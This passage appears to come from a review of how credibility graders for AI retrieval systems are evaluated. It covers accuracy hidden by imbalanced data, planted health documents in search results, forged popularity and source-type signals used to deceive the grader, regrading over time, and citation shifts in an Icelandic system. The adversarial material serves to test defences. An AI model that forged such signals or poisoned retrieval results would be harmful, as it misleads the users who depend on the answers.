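An overall score can hide poor results on a small group. Eldifrawi and colleagues rated how factual sites were with 95% accuracy but a macro F1 score of only 0.80, which suggests that the method did worse on the less common ratings. Of their 25,141 articles, 59% covered politics and current affairs and just 251 covered food and drink, so a good overall result would be weak evidence that the method works on recipes or diet advice.

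Kondrup and colleagues also sorted sites into credible and not credible, and report 85% accuracy on more than 660,000 domains. Well over 90% of the labels came from lists of phishing and legitimate sites, and fewer than 5,000 domains came from the misinformation lists, so this figure mainly measures how well the model recognises phishing.

An average can hide opposite results, as it does for the planted health documents. Under the rule Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested, the planted documents' share of the top five results halved for questions about vaccine safety and antibiotic resistance, but rose from 0.20 to 0.30 for cancer screening and treatments. With two questions per topic, these differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer would want to investigate the cancer results before using the rule.

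Loth and colleagues and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues both warn that their data covers mostly English-language sites. The Icelandic study helps fill this gap, but it covers only one language and one political question.

### Items built to deceive the grader

A test on ordinary pages can't show how a grader will perform against someone who knows how it works. A tester could start by raising each signal an attacker can forge to its maximum and recording how much the grade changes. Forged popularity can add 0.3 to the grade in the weighted average at the start of this section, but only 0.05 in the formula from Loth and colleagues. They don't report a test with forged items, however.

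Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also labeled planted documents as coming from a more reliable type of source, which made them harder to keep out of the results. A more demanding test would let the attacker revise each item after seeing its grade and measure the time or money needed to get one accepted.

### Testing again later

A grader that worked last year may fail on new sites or new kinds of forgery. A developer can check for this by freezing the grader and testing it on items published afterwards. The study by Eldifrawi and colleagues includes 30 new sites for this purpose. Kondrup and colleagues provide monthly snapshots of the web, which would let a developer see how quickly predictions get worse. Loth and colleagues plan to update their grades, but the published version describes sites as they were in February 2026.

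Graded items need regrading over time, because a site can change hands and someone can find a flaw in a program. A developer could recheck widely used items often and the rest on a schedule, and regrade any item as soon as its owner or files change.

Changes to the surrounding system also call for a new test. In the answers reviewers assessed, the Icelandic system never cited RÚV, the country's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment with the list of trusted sites, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The assessed answers and the experiment used the same model, questions and search tool. Einarsson and colleagues found only two differences that might explain the change. The runs were a few days apart, and the experiment required the model to return its citations in a fixed format.
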